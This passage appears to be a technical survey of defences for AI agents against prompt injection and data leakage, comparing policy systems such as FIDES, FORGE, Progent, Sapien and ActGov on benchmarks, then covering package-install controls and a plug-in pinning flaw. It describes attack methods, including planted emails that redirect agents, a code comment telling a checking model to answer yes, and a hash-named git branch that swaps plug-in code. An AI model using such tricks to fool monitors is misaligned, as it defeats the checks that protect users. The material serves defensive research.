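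The blocking follows from fixed rules, so repeating the same attack adds little, and having only five trials matters less than it would for a defence that worked only some of the time. The harmless task is a weaker test, because its recipient had a high enough clearance for all three policies. The Bell-LaPadula rule compared the recipient's clearance with the agent's, not with the document's level, so it would have stopped a top-secret agent from emailing even an unclassified document to a colleague with a lower clearance.

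The AgentDojo comparison shows more of the drawbacks. Palumbo and colleagues used GPT-4o and ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks in each of five rounds. The results below are for agents that also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. The tool filter is a simpler defence in which a language model chooses at the start which tools the task needs.

| Defence added to the reminder | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack |
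|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FIDES's policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent merely attempts the forbidden calls. If attempts that FORGE blocked count as failed attacks, the last two attack rates fall to 0.3% and 0.2%. In the remaining successful attacks, the agent's final answer named a hotel that the attacker wanted it to recommend. The agent made no tool call to do this, so the monitor had nothing to check.

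The provenance policy completes nearly twice as many harmless tasks because it checks where the details of a call came from. FIDES's policy forbids consequential calls once the context contains untrusted text. The provenance policy allows such a call if the user asked for that kind of action and the destination or target comes from an accepted source, such as the user's request. For example, if the user asks the agent to email a summary of a web page to a named manager, the agent may read the page and then send the email. It may not send the email to an address that appears only on the page.

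Some targets are harder to check because the request doesn't name them. When a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy finds that file in the directory listing and checks that the agent has chosen it. An agent could get around this by deleting the file and listing the directory again, which would make another file the largest. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a rule that every listing in the context must select the same file. Without the reminder, three attacks still got the agent to book an expensive hotel because the policy could not check the user's limits on price and rating.

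The provenance policy is too lenient for the price list. The engineer asked for a push and named the repository, so the published rules would allow the push even if it contained prices. The rules stop an attacker from choosing the destination, but they don't check whether everyone at an approved destination may read the data. FIDES's reader lists make that check. A good policy for this job would need both protections, and the good push would still carry the "staff only" label.

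The 33.2% for FIDES's policy also does not fairly measure FIDES as a whole, because Palumbo and colleagues applied the policy to AgentDojo's built-in agent, apparently without FIDES's method of hiding data in variables. That method had recovered some of the lost work in Costa and colleagues' tests.

The models are also old. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from April 2025. The best recent models resisted nearly all the attacks in Trajectory Labs' tests, so the drop from 14.1% to under 1% probably overstates how much protection a policy would add for them against known attacks. The results may also overstate how much a policy hurts task performance, since o1 handled FIDES's variables much better than GPT-4o did.

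Palumbo and colleagues tested the enforcement of customer-service rules on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Enforcing the rules raised the share of airline tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5%, and of retail tasks from 86.3% to 87.4%. An explained refusal can evidently steer an agent back to the right procedure. However, the rules concerned refunds and bookings, and nobody attacked the agents.

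### Telling the agent about the labels

Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that the usual comparison is unfair to labels because it compares a labelled agent that must finish without human help with an unprotected agent that can, in effect, receive unlimited human approvals. Many real products ask for approval before consequential actions, so labels can also save work by showing which requests are unnecessary.

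On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, a plain agent that needed approval for every consequential action required 48.2 approvals in total for the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8, while all three agents completed similar numbers of tasks. The plain agent could finish only 24.3% of the tasks without any approvals, compared with 35.5% for the labelled agent and 50.1% for FIDES.

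Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that shows the agent the current labels and each tool's policy. Before opening a variable, the agent has to explain why it needs the contents and which calls will follow. Prudentia finished 59.1% of the tasks without help. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many interventions as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

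The agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. The safety of this depends on the user reading the email carefully, because any instruction they overlook would count as trusted for the rest of the task. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people make these decisions correctly, but Anthropic's study of permission prompts gives reason to doubt that.

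Endorsement would be especially risky in the price-list example because Prudentia allows data to leave if either of the two conditions holds. If the engineer endorsed the package's documentation when the agent asked to open it, the context would stay trusted. The agent could then push the prices to the contractors without asking again, even though the engineer only meant that the documentation looked harmless.

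Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out the matching option for secrecy, which would let a user mark private data as public. They argue that the user should approve each release separately because the right decision depends on the situation.

### Uncertain labels

All these systems assume that somebody knows the correct label. Often a classifier has to estimate whether a file contains confidential data, and the monitor turns that estimate into a yes or no. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how this discards information about risk. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of being sensitive and another 25%. With a threshold of 50%, the monitor treats both as harmless, along with any document based on them. But the chance that at least one is sensitive is about 59% if the two are independent,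 and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

Their method keeps the probabilities and calculates the worst case. In their example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it out. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the chance that the outgoing file is sensitive is

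0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the events may be related. If the tool fails only on files that really are sensitive, and only when file B is harmless, the chance is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks at 30% would stop the file under this worst-case calculation but send it under the calculation that assumes the events are independent.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues compared their method with fixed thresholds on recorded command-line tasks. At a risk limit of 50%, the best fixed threshold caught 70.2% of the actions that should have been blocked. Their method caught all of them with no false alarms, in an average of 0.2 seconds. The test used short tasks with randomly generated probabilities, so it shows that the calculation works but not how well real classifiers would perform. The method also assumes that attackers cannot make the classifier or the redaction tool fail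 more often, which is doubtful if they write the text being checked.

Over-labelling takes the form of an overestimated risk here. If an agent combines 20 files, each with a 5% chance of containing a price, the worst-case risk is 20 × 0.05 = 100%, although it would be 64% if the files were independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach 100% on long tasks. Their method also requires knowing in advance how each command passes data on. This is easy for a command that copies a file, but the scripts that programming agents write cannot be modelled beforehand.

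## Can the rules be written from the user's request?

FORGE's provenance policy permits an action partly because the user asked for it, so something has to determine what each request covers. Security staff can't write new rules for every task. A language model can turn the request into rules before the agent starts, and an ordinary program can then enforce them. The quality of the rules depends on how well the model interprets the request, and requests leave out a lot. The engineer who wants a price calculator may not know which packages it will need, or think to mention that contractors can read the repository.

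### Conseca

In Conseca, an early design by Tsai and Bagdasarian, a model generates the rules before the agent starts. It receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, and some trusted context, such as the date and file names. For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what conditions a call's arguments must meet, and the reason in plain language. A program checks every proposed call against these conditions and returns its decision with the reason.

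The rule generator never receives the emails or files that the agent will read, because an attacker may have written them. The developer decides which context to trust. Giving the generator more context makes the rules more accurate but also gives attackers more ways to insert instructions, since even an email address can be long enough to hold one.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The generated policy forbids deleting emails. It allows sending them if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains `@work.com` and the subject contains "urgent". According to the reason beside the rule, the recipient must be on the list of work addresses. As printed, however, the condition only checks that the address contains `@work.com`, so it would accept anyone at the company and even `eve@work.com.example.net`, which is on a different domain. Conseca relies on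 experts to notice such mismatches.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, five times each, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade every change. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca permitted the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Because they planted only one email, this test illustrates the idea but doesn't measure how often it works.

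Conseca checks each call separately, so it cannot require a payment to go to an account that an earlier lookup returned. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggested policies over whole sequences of actions for future work.

### Progent

Sometimes the agent learns only during the task what the request involves. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model revise the rules as the agent works. They control the revisions with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. For each proposed new policy P′, the solver checks whether

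A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If a new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise, it expands the agent's permissions and needs approval. An injected instruction may lead the model to propose new permissions, but they cannot take effect without approval.

In the main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

| What the agent has just read | Proposed change to the rules | Result |
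|---|---|---|
| Only the request | Allow a search for Alice's email | Initial policy |
| Alice's email, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Also allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack | Expansion, needs approval |
| The user's Slack details | Allow Slack messages only to the account `alice` | Narrowing, automatic |
| An email with an injected instruction to forward the inbox | Also allow sending email | Expansion, which the approver can refuse |

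After the approval in the second row, the agent is allowed to message anyone on Slack for a short time. The solver's check prevents permissions from expanding without approval, but an approved permission can still be too broad.

With GPT-4o, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, every expansion of the policy was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. With no revisions, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from the initial policy, which the model wrote before it saw any untrusted text. A careful human reviewer reduced the rate to zero. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

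Critics have focused on the revisions. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper written mostly at NVIDIA, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) object that Progent feeds unrestricted tool results to the model that rewrites the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly warns that hostile results may loosen the policy. The solver detects expansions of the policy, but this answers the objection only if somebody refuses the bad ones. Under automatic approval, they take effect anyway. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on the revisions, which raised the attack success rate only slightly, but a more determined attacker might do better.

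For the price calculator, Progent could start by blocking all package installs. Once the agent had found a suitable package, the model would propose allowing that one package by name, and the engineer would have to approve it. Asking about a named package gives the engineer more information than asking whether the agent may install packages in general.

### Intent-based authorization

Zaharia and colleagues describe a simpler policy in Omnigent, called intent-based authorization, which stores the user's original request and compares every tool call with it. If the user asked for changes to a slide presentation, the agent may read and write that presentation, but the policy blocks an attempt to use GitHub. Databricks presents this as an addition to ordinary permissions. An agent may be allowed to read a table and grant other people access to it, but during a read-only job it should only read.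 The policy can also require the user's consent.

In the terms used here, this policy is contextual rather than stateful, because the stored request never changes.

This policy would probably stop the engineer's agent from emailing the price list to a stranger. It would do little to stop a push that contains real prices, because reading the list (R), installing a package (I) and pushing the code (P) all serve the declared purpose. The comparison would have to cover the contents of the commits as well as the type of action.

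### How Sapien builds and enforces a policy

Sapien, by Tiffany and colleagues, uses policies that describe whole sequences of tool calls. Before the agent starts, a generator model receives only the user's request and the tool documentation. It drafts a policy and a rationale. It then checks the draft for common faults, such as leaving out a tool the agent needs to read data, and writes the final version. The agent also receives the policy so it can plan its work around it.

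The basic form is a regular expression, a notation that programmers normally use to search for patterns in text. Sapien uses tool calls in place of letters:

- `a . b` means a, then b.
- `a + b` means either a or b.
- `a*` means a any number of times, including none.
- `a || b` means both, with their steps interleaved in any order.

A policy can use values from earlier calls to limit later calls. Writing `@x` after a call stores its details and its result under the name x. If the user writes "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy can require the agent to read the invoices before paying. It can also fix the recipient as Acme and compare the amount with the stored invoice. The generator writes such comparisons as short Python functions. An attacker who tampers with an invoice can change the amount that the function reads, but not the function itself or the recipient.

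Some requests delegate part of the work to a document, for example "Do the tasks on my TODO list", followed by the list's web address. The initial policy permits only one call, to fetch that page, and leaves a hole marked `defer`. After the agent fetches the page, the generator fills the hole based on the page's contents. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this respects the user's intent, because the user has in effect made the page part of the request. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore add a harmful task openly, without a prompt injection.

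Ordinary code can't check every condition in a policy. If the user wants to email Alice a summary of a document, no simple function can determine whether the email is a faithful summary. The policy can use another model to answer that one yes-or-no question, giving it only the document and the email. If an attacker fools this model, the policy's other conditions still limit the agent to sending one email, and only to Alice.

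To track progress, Sapien converts the policy into a state machine, much like Schneider's security automaton. One call can fit several parts of the policy. Suppose the agent must forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and each job begins with an inbox search. When the agent searches for "Bob", the search could belong to either job, so Sapien keeps both possibilities, each with its own stored values. After a search for "Acme", two possibilities remain, which assign the search results to the jobs in opposite ways. When the agent forwards the invoice, only one of them satisfies the policy's conditions, and Sapien discards the other. If no possibility permits a call, Sapien refuses it and returns the condition that failed, so that the agent can correct itself.

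### A policy for the price list

Suppose the engineer writes, "Build a price calculator from our confidential price list and push it to the team repository." The policy below is an untested example in Sapien's style, with invented tool names.

```
read_prices@prices
. ( search_registry@found
  + install_package(name=PREDICATE(was_found))
  + edit_code
  + run_tests )*
. push_code(repo="team/calculator",
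            commits=PREDICATE(no_prices))

def was_found(name):
    # each search result is a list of package names
    return any(name in s.result for s in found)

def no_prices(commits):
    return verify_with_ai(
        "Is this code free of prices from the list?",
        commits, prices.result)
```

The agent must read the price list first. It may then search for packages, install them, edit the code and run tests any number of times, and finally push once to the named repository.

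The `was_found` condition is the policy's weak point. The request does not mention a currency package, so the generator cannot put its name in the policy. If the policy forbade all installations, the agent might be unable to finish the job, and if it allowed any package, an attacker could choose one through injected text. `was_found` accepts any name that a registry search has returned. This stops the agent from installing a package it has never looked up, but a malicious package that an attacker has already registered would pass if a search returned it.

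A `defer` hole would not solve this. Sapien can trust a TODO list because the user named it, but the engineer never told the agent to install whatever the registry suggests. If the engineer had written "use only packages on our approved list", the policy could require the agent to read that list and choose from it.

The condition on prices depends on one word in the request, "confidential". Without it, the generator would be unlikely to write `no_prices`, because neither the request nor the tool documentation specifies who may see the list. Even with that word, the generator cannot detect that contractors can read the repository. Conseca's trusted context could include the repository's readers if the developer thought to supply them.

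The policy also requires the agent to read the prices before installing anything. Installing first can be safer, but the generator cannot infer that from the request.

### Sapien's results

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash. In each run, the same model served as both agent and policy generator. They compared Sapien with an unrestricted agent and with a simpler contextual policy, an allowlist of tools that a model chose for each request.

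AgentDojo provided 97 short tasks and 949 combinations of a task with an attacker's goal. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks, which can take dozens of steps and involve 32 applications. It has no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212, aimed at the tools and data that the tasks use.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Most security tests instead plant an injection and count how often the model obeys it. The researchers trusted the generator's initial policy and any hole it filled from untampered text. They assumed that every yes-or-no check would pass and that a hole filled from tampered text would permit every tool. Under these assumptions, an unrestricted agent blocks no attacks. Automated checks included replaying known attacks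 and having another agent search for a way past the policy, and people decided the remaining cases.

| Test | Attacks | Blocked by allowlist | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. An agent that only summarises emails, for example, doesn't need a payment tool. Toolathlon is closer to the price-list example, where the bad push uses the same tool as the good one. Sapien blocked twice as many of those attacks as the allowlist, but 75 of the 212 remained possible.

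These figures estimate how much protection would be left if the model's resistance failed entirely, so they can't be compared directly with the attack rates in FORGE's or Trajectory Labs' tests, where the model had a chance to resist. The estimate may be somewhat too favourable, because the searching agent and the human reviewers may have missed some ways through a policy.

The policies blocked little legitimate work. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents. On the full Toolathlon set, the success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. Across the four models on the 20-task subset, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. Failures often came from wrong guesses about data that the generator had not seen. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the request, but the database listed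 the hotel as "London Luxury".

The main drawback is the added time. On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien spent an average of 148 seconds generating each policy. Tasks took a mean of 679 seconds, 24% longer than the unrestricted agent's 548. The agent made up some of the generation time by needing about 20% fewer steps on tasks it completed both with and without Sapien, probably because the policy showed it how to proceed. On AgentDojo's short tasks, the mean time ranged from 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and from 12 to 62 without it, depending on the model. That delay would annoy someone who wanted a quick answer but matter less to an engineer whose agent was going to work for an hour.

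### Attacks that depend on meaning

Of the attacks that Sapien could not rule out, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depend on the meaning of content. In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection to a "strong hire". The agent uses the right tool and writes to the right file, so a condition on the tool or the file name cannot detect the change. Sapien can use a model to check whether the summary is faithful, but the analysis assumes that the attacker can fool that model. In practice the check would stop some of these attacks, though the results do not show how many.

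This group also includes tasks where the user told the agent to follow a document that the attacker had altered. Other attacks require no tool call. One attacker goal in AgentDojo is only to make the agent write a particular sentence in its answer, and it accounts for 36% of the successful attacks there.

A push containing prices belongs in the same group. Under the illustrative policy, a hijacked agent could add a code comment telling the checking model to answer yes. The fixed conditions would still restrict the push to the team's repository, but contractors can read that repository.

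On AgentDojo, another 16.1% of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policies left reading tools largely unrestricted. In these cases, the attacker only wanted the agent to visit a web address. The same permission would be more dangerous in a session with the price list, because the agent could write prices into the address.

Imprecise policies allowed the rest, which made up 1.8% of the remaining attacks on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon. Some policies named the correct GitHub repository but not the file, so an attacker could change other files in it. Another policy misspelled a parameter's name, which left the real parameter unrestricted. An automatic comparison with the tool's documentation would have caught that error.

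### Does the policy match what the user meant?

Palumbo and colleagues object that there is no formal guarantee that a generated policy represents the user's intentions, even if a program enforces it perfectly. FORGE therefore requires a policy fixed before the agent starts. They call the verified generation of policies for individual tasks an open problem.

Tiffany and colleagues answer that the generator works under much safer conditions than the agent. It normally sees no untrusted text, so an attacker can't reach it. It also has one limited job, while the agent makes a long series of decisions in which errors can accumulate. This argument addresses manipulation well, but the generator could still misread the user's request. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that it can write policies that are too broad or too tight, and the misspelled parameter shows that this can happen without an attacker.

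The isolation also assumes that the tool documentation is honest. This is reasonable for a company's own tools, but the documentation for a third-party add-on could contain malicious instructions aimed at the generator.

FORGE can have the same translation problem, because people can write its rules in ordinary language and have a model translate them into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues say that this translation carries no guarantee either. They check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule follows from a requirement. But a company that translates its rules once can have an expert read the result, whereas Sapien writes a new policy for each task and is meant to work without human review.

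A company can also combine the two approaches by placing fixed rules above the generated ones. Progent supports this with "generic policies", which are written by people and apply to every task. If a generic policy forbids a call, the generated policy cannot permit it, which limits the damage from a generator's mistake. But a generic permission also overrides the generated policy. If a company permits web browsing in all sessions, the generator cannot restrict it in a session with confidential data, so generic rules are safer as prohibitions.

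Xiang and colleagues also argue that a policy written at the start may not fit what the agent later discovers. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The evidence is in a log file that nobody mentioned, and the agent can't tell which other files it needs until it has read the log. Sapien can fill in a missing part when the user has named its source, but Tiffany and colleagues concede that a task can fail if a broken tool requires an unforeseen workaround. Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, so the benchmark hardly tests this weakness.

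If the policy can change, untrusted text can influence the change. Fixed code often can't determine whether a new web address or file is relevant to the user's task. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models have to make some security decisions, but only on narrow questions and with limited information. The model would receive a structured record of the task and the proposed change, such as "install library X", but not the web page that recommended it. Sapien's yes-or-no checks are also narrow, although they may show the model untrusted text. Both sides accept that a model has to judge some questions of meaning, so they mainly disagree about when the rules may change.

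Hiding the web page from the judging model protects the model from injected instructions but leaves it with little evidence about a package. The proposal "install `currency-tools`" fits the price calculator equally well whether the package is legitimate or malicious. Xiang and colleagues argue that such cases may need human judgement or a company rule. People make the same mistake when they follow troubleshooting instructions from the internet without checking them.

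### ActGov

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, have a model propose general rules before deployment and a solver check them. The model works from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and records of attacks. Its rules use a fixed set of facts, each with only a few possible values, such as whether a call sends data out or whether one of its details came from an untrusted source. The solver then searches for a case that the rules allow but a safety requirement forbids:

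∃ r, v : Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Here r is a combination of facts, v is the decision, Domain(r) means that r is possible, P is the rules and A is the requirement. If the solver finds such a case, the model revises the rules. If it finds none for any requirement, the rules are ready for an administrator to review. During a task, ActGov limits the agent to the tools and resources needed for the request, then applies the checked rules. A program makes the decision, using facts from a model where finding them requires understanding language.

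The solver checks every possible combination of facts, which no set of test cases could do in a large system. It cannot show that people chose the right requirements or that the model reports the facts correctly. If the model mistakes an address in an injected email for one the user supplied, the checked rules may allow the attack.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks in which legitimate instructions can also come from third parties. The table shows their results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent. "Completed" refers to tasks without an attack.

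| Defence | AgentDojo: completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov with rules from the other benchmark | 22.4% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Progent completed more tasks than ActGov on AgentDojo but far fewer on AgentDyn, which supports the criticism that AgentDojo is too easy a test for policies that cope badly with change. But ActGov had an advantage in both tests because, unlike Progent, it was prepared using the benchmarks themselves. Zhang and colleagues developed its rules on half of each benchmark's attack combinations, over ten rounds with GPT-5.5 and human review, and then tested it on the other half.

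The last row shows how much ActGov depends on that preparation. Rules from one benchmark blocked every attack on the other but also blocked most of the legitimate work. A company would therefore have to develop and check new rules whenever its agents took on an unfamiliar kind of task, work that generating a policy from each request was supposed to avoid.

For the price list, a solver could prove that the rules never let the agent push anything marked as containing prices to a repository that outsiders can read, but a model would still have to decide whether to mark the push. Writing a rule for the package is no easier, because the package's name would come from documentation or a search result, and both are untrusted. A rule that accepted only names supplied by the user would block the currency package. ActGov can require approval instead, but then the engineer has to decide whether a stranger's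 package is safe to install.

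## How should the installation of packages be controlled?

When an agent proposes to install a third-party package, the engineer often sees little more than its name. Installers and registries offer controls that can settle part of the decision in advance, at different points between choosing a package name and first importing its code. These controls do not depend on what the agent has read, so a session in which it has read a confidential price list also needs its own rules.

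### The name

An approved list limits the agent to packages that somebody has already accepted. A company can enforce the list through an internal mirror, a server that holds copies of the approved packages and replaces the public registry. A request for an invented or misspelled name then fails because the mirror has no such package.

The list matters more for agents than for people because agents add packages that nobody asked for. Tencent (2026) warns that attackers can study which dependencies a model tends to choose, then poison one or exploit known flaws in it.

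The main drawback is the work of reviewing packages. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that the firm Bloom Security estimates agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, or about 16 per working day, not counting dependencies. Many are presumably repeats that need no new review, but the engineer's currency package would have to wait until somebody had looked at it.

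A list of approved package names also fails when one of those packages becomes malicious. Raj (2026) describes an attack on August 4, 2026, in which new versions of keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache stole credentials during installation. Together, the packages have more than 500 million weekly downloads, so many approved lists would have included them. A mirror that copied new versions automatically would have distributed the malicious ones.

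### The version

Without a lock file, the installer usually takes the newest version, which the fewest people have examined. A minimum age makes it ignore versions published too recently. According to npm's *Config*, the installer then chooses the newest version that is old enough, and the command fails only if there is none.

The minimum release age is easy to set incorrectly. mcollina points out in *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* that each installer has its own name and unit for the setting. npm counts in days and pnpm in minutes. An engineer who copied pnpm's value of 1,440 into npm's settings would block every package version published in the last four years, while copying npm's value of 7 into pnpm's settings would create a delay of only seven minutes.

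pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* justifies the delay on the grounds that security companies detect compromised packages early and the npm registry usually removes them within hours. Not everybody accepts this. InfoQ (2026) reports a debate among developers about whether a waiting period would meaningfully help detection. If everyone waited, there would be no early victims to raise the alarm. Companies that scan new releases don't need victims, however, and one of the 15 systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package was such a scanner.

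Seven malicious releases or campaigns with published timelines give a rough test. mcollina cites the first three as examples of attacks that a 24-hour delay filters out.

| Malicious release | Time available | Stopped by one day | Stopped by seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios 1.14.1 | Less than a day | Yes | Yes |
| ua-parser-js | Less than a day | Yes | Yes |
| Solana web3.js | Less than a day | Yes | Yes |
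| Claude Mythos 5's PyPI package | About an hour | Yes | Yes |
| Data stealer in the Solana toolkit | At least 12 days | No | No |
| codexui-android | About a month | No | No |
| PhantomRaven | Up to three months | Mostly no | Mostly no |

PhantomRaven was a campaign of 126 credential-stealing npm packages that began in August 2025. According to technology24foryou's *NPM flooded with malicious packages downloaded more than 86,000 times* (2025), about 80 of them were still available on October 29.

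Each limit stops four of the seven, or 57%. The sample is too small and selective to give a real rate. Three of the four successes come from somebody recommending the setting, and attacks that last for weeks attract more reporting. The longer limit would add only releases that the registry removed between the first day and the seventh, and the sample contains none. Such releases surely exist, but we can't tell from these cases how common they are.

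The same delay holds back security fixes. If a project needs ten urgent fixes in a year and would otherwise install each one immediately, a one-day limit adds 10 days of exposure in total and a seven-day limit adds 70. Publishing a fix also reveals to attackers where the flaw was, which makes the delay dangerous. When the limit blocks a fix, npm's repair command, `npm audit fix`, keeps the vulnerable version, prints a warning and exits with an error.

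A person can exempt the package that contains the fix, but the exemption doesn't cover that package's dependencies, so a fix that relies on another new release may still have to wait. Routine updates can also fail. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* traces failed automatic builds to caniuse-lite, a package that has a new version almost every day.

For updates, a one-day wait with exemptions for urgent fixes looks like the better setting. A longer wait makes more sense for a package the project has never used, because the project has no vulnerable copy to fix. At Softjourn, an agent recommended a malicious package whose repository was only a few days old, and a seven-day wait would have blocked it.

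### The download

A lock file can store each package's version and a checksum, which is a short value that the installer calculates from the archive's contents. Any change to the archive changes the checksum. On the next installation, the installer recalculates the checksum and stops if it differs from the stored one. This protects against substituted archives and unexpected updates. It doesn't protect the first installation of the currency package, because the installer records the checksum of whatever it receives.

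A drawback of lock files is that updates, including security fixes, arrive only when somebody changes the file. Tools can also misread it. For example, pnpm's lock file can consist of two documents, and according to pnpm, a vulnerability scanner that reads only the first will report no dependencies and no vulnerabilities, without any error.

Plug-ins for coding agents rely on a similar guarantee. Marketplaces tie each plug-in to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of a git repository. Reviewers approve that snapshot, and the agent should then install only that snapshot. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the right snapshot but did not check that they had received it.

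Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains the trick. Git allows a branch to have almost any name, including one that looks exactly like a commit hash. If a string matches both a branch and a commit, git prefers the branch. The attack on the first three agents therefore needs only a few steps:

1. The marketplace approves a harmless commit and records its hash.
2. Whoever controls the plug-in's repository creates a branch with that hash as its name, points it at malicious code and makes it the default branch.
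3. The agent asks git for the hash, and git checks out the branch.
4. The agent installs the malicious code and reports a successful installation of the approved commit.

Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit, but then ran a second command that an attacker could divert with a default branch called `FETCH_HEAD`.

Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins automatically by default, as Trent notes, so an attacker who controls a plug-in's repository could replace a plug-in that had been harmless for months without the user doing anything. Such control is realistic, since AIR had earlier found 925 skills whose repositories outsiders could take over. AIR sells its own vetted marketplace, and its figure of millions of vulnerable agents counts those exposed to attack, not those attacked.

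The repair is one comparison after the checkout. In shell commands, it could look like this:

```
git checkout "$PINNED_HASH"
test "$(git rev-parse HEAD)" = "$PINNED_HASH" || exit 1
```

Anthropic added a check in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI added one in Codex 0.146.0. When Constantin wrote, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. A marketplace can block the branch trick by accepting only hosts that, like GitHub, reject branch names that look like hashes, but this does not stop the Gemini CLI variant.

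Unpinned plug-ins are even easier to attack. Red Hat (2026) warns that a user who reinstalls an unpinned Claude Code plug-in gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment.

### Proof of origin

An npm package can come with a provenance attestation, a signed record of the repository and automated build that produced it. The command `npm audit signatures` checks these records. If an attacker steals a maintainer's password and publishes from a laptop, the new version has no such record, so an installer can refuse it. pnpm has an optional setting that rejects a version whose evidence of origin is weaker than that of earlier releases. Older packages often have no attestation, so a rule that requires one needs exceptions for them.

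Attackers have responded by taking over the build itself. SLSA (2026), the project that defines the format of these attestations, describes an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Malicious code from a poisoned build cache ran during TanStack's release process, found a temporary publishing token in the build machine's memory, and released 84 malicious packages. The packages' attestations named the correct repository, build process and branch.

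In June 2026, an attacker used a compromised account to add a counterfeit release process to temporary branches of Red Hat's repositories. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that more than 30 packages were released with valid attestations and passed every trust control in the path. The August attack on keyv also produced valid signatures. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case in September. Provenance records where a package came from, so even an accurate record offers no protection when the source itself is compromised.

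A flaw made public in October 2026 showed that npm could also misidentify who controlled the source. Bloom Security discovered the flaw, which Zorz (2026) describes in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. Under Trusted Publishing, a maintainer names the GitHub repository and workflow file that may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, and npm exchanges it for permission to publish that lasts a few minutes, so there is no long-lived password to steal.

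npm identified the repository by its address, in the form `owner/repository`. GitHub also gives each repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in the token, but npm did not check them. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old address could become free. An attacker could register it, add a workflow file with the expected name, and publish new versions of the maintainer's package.

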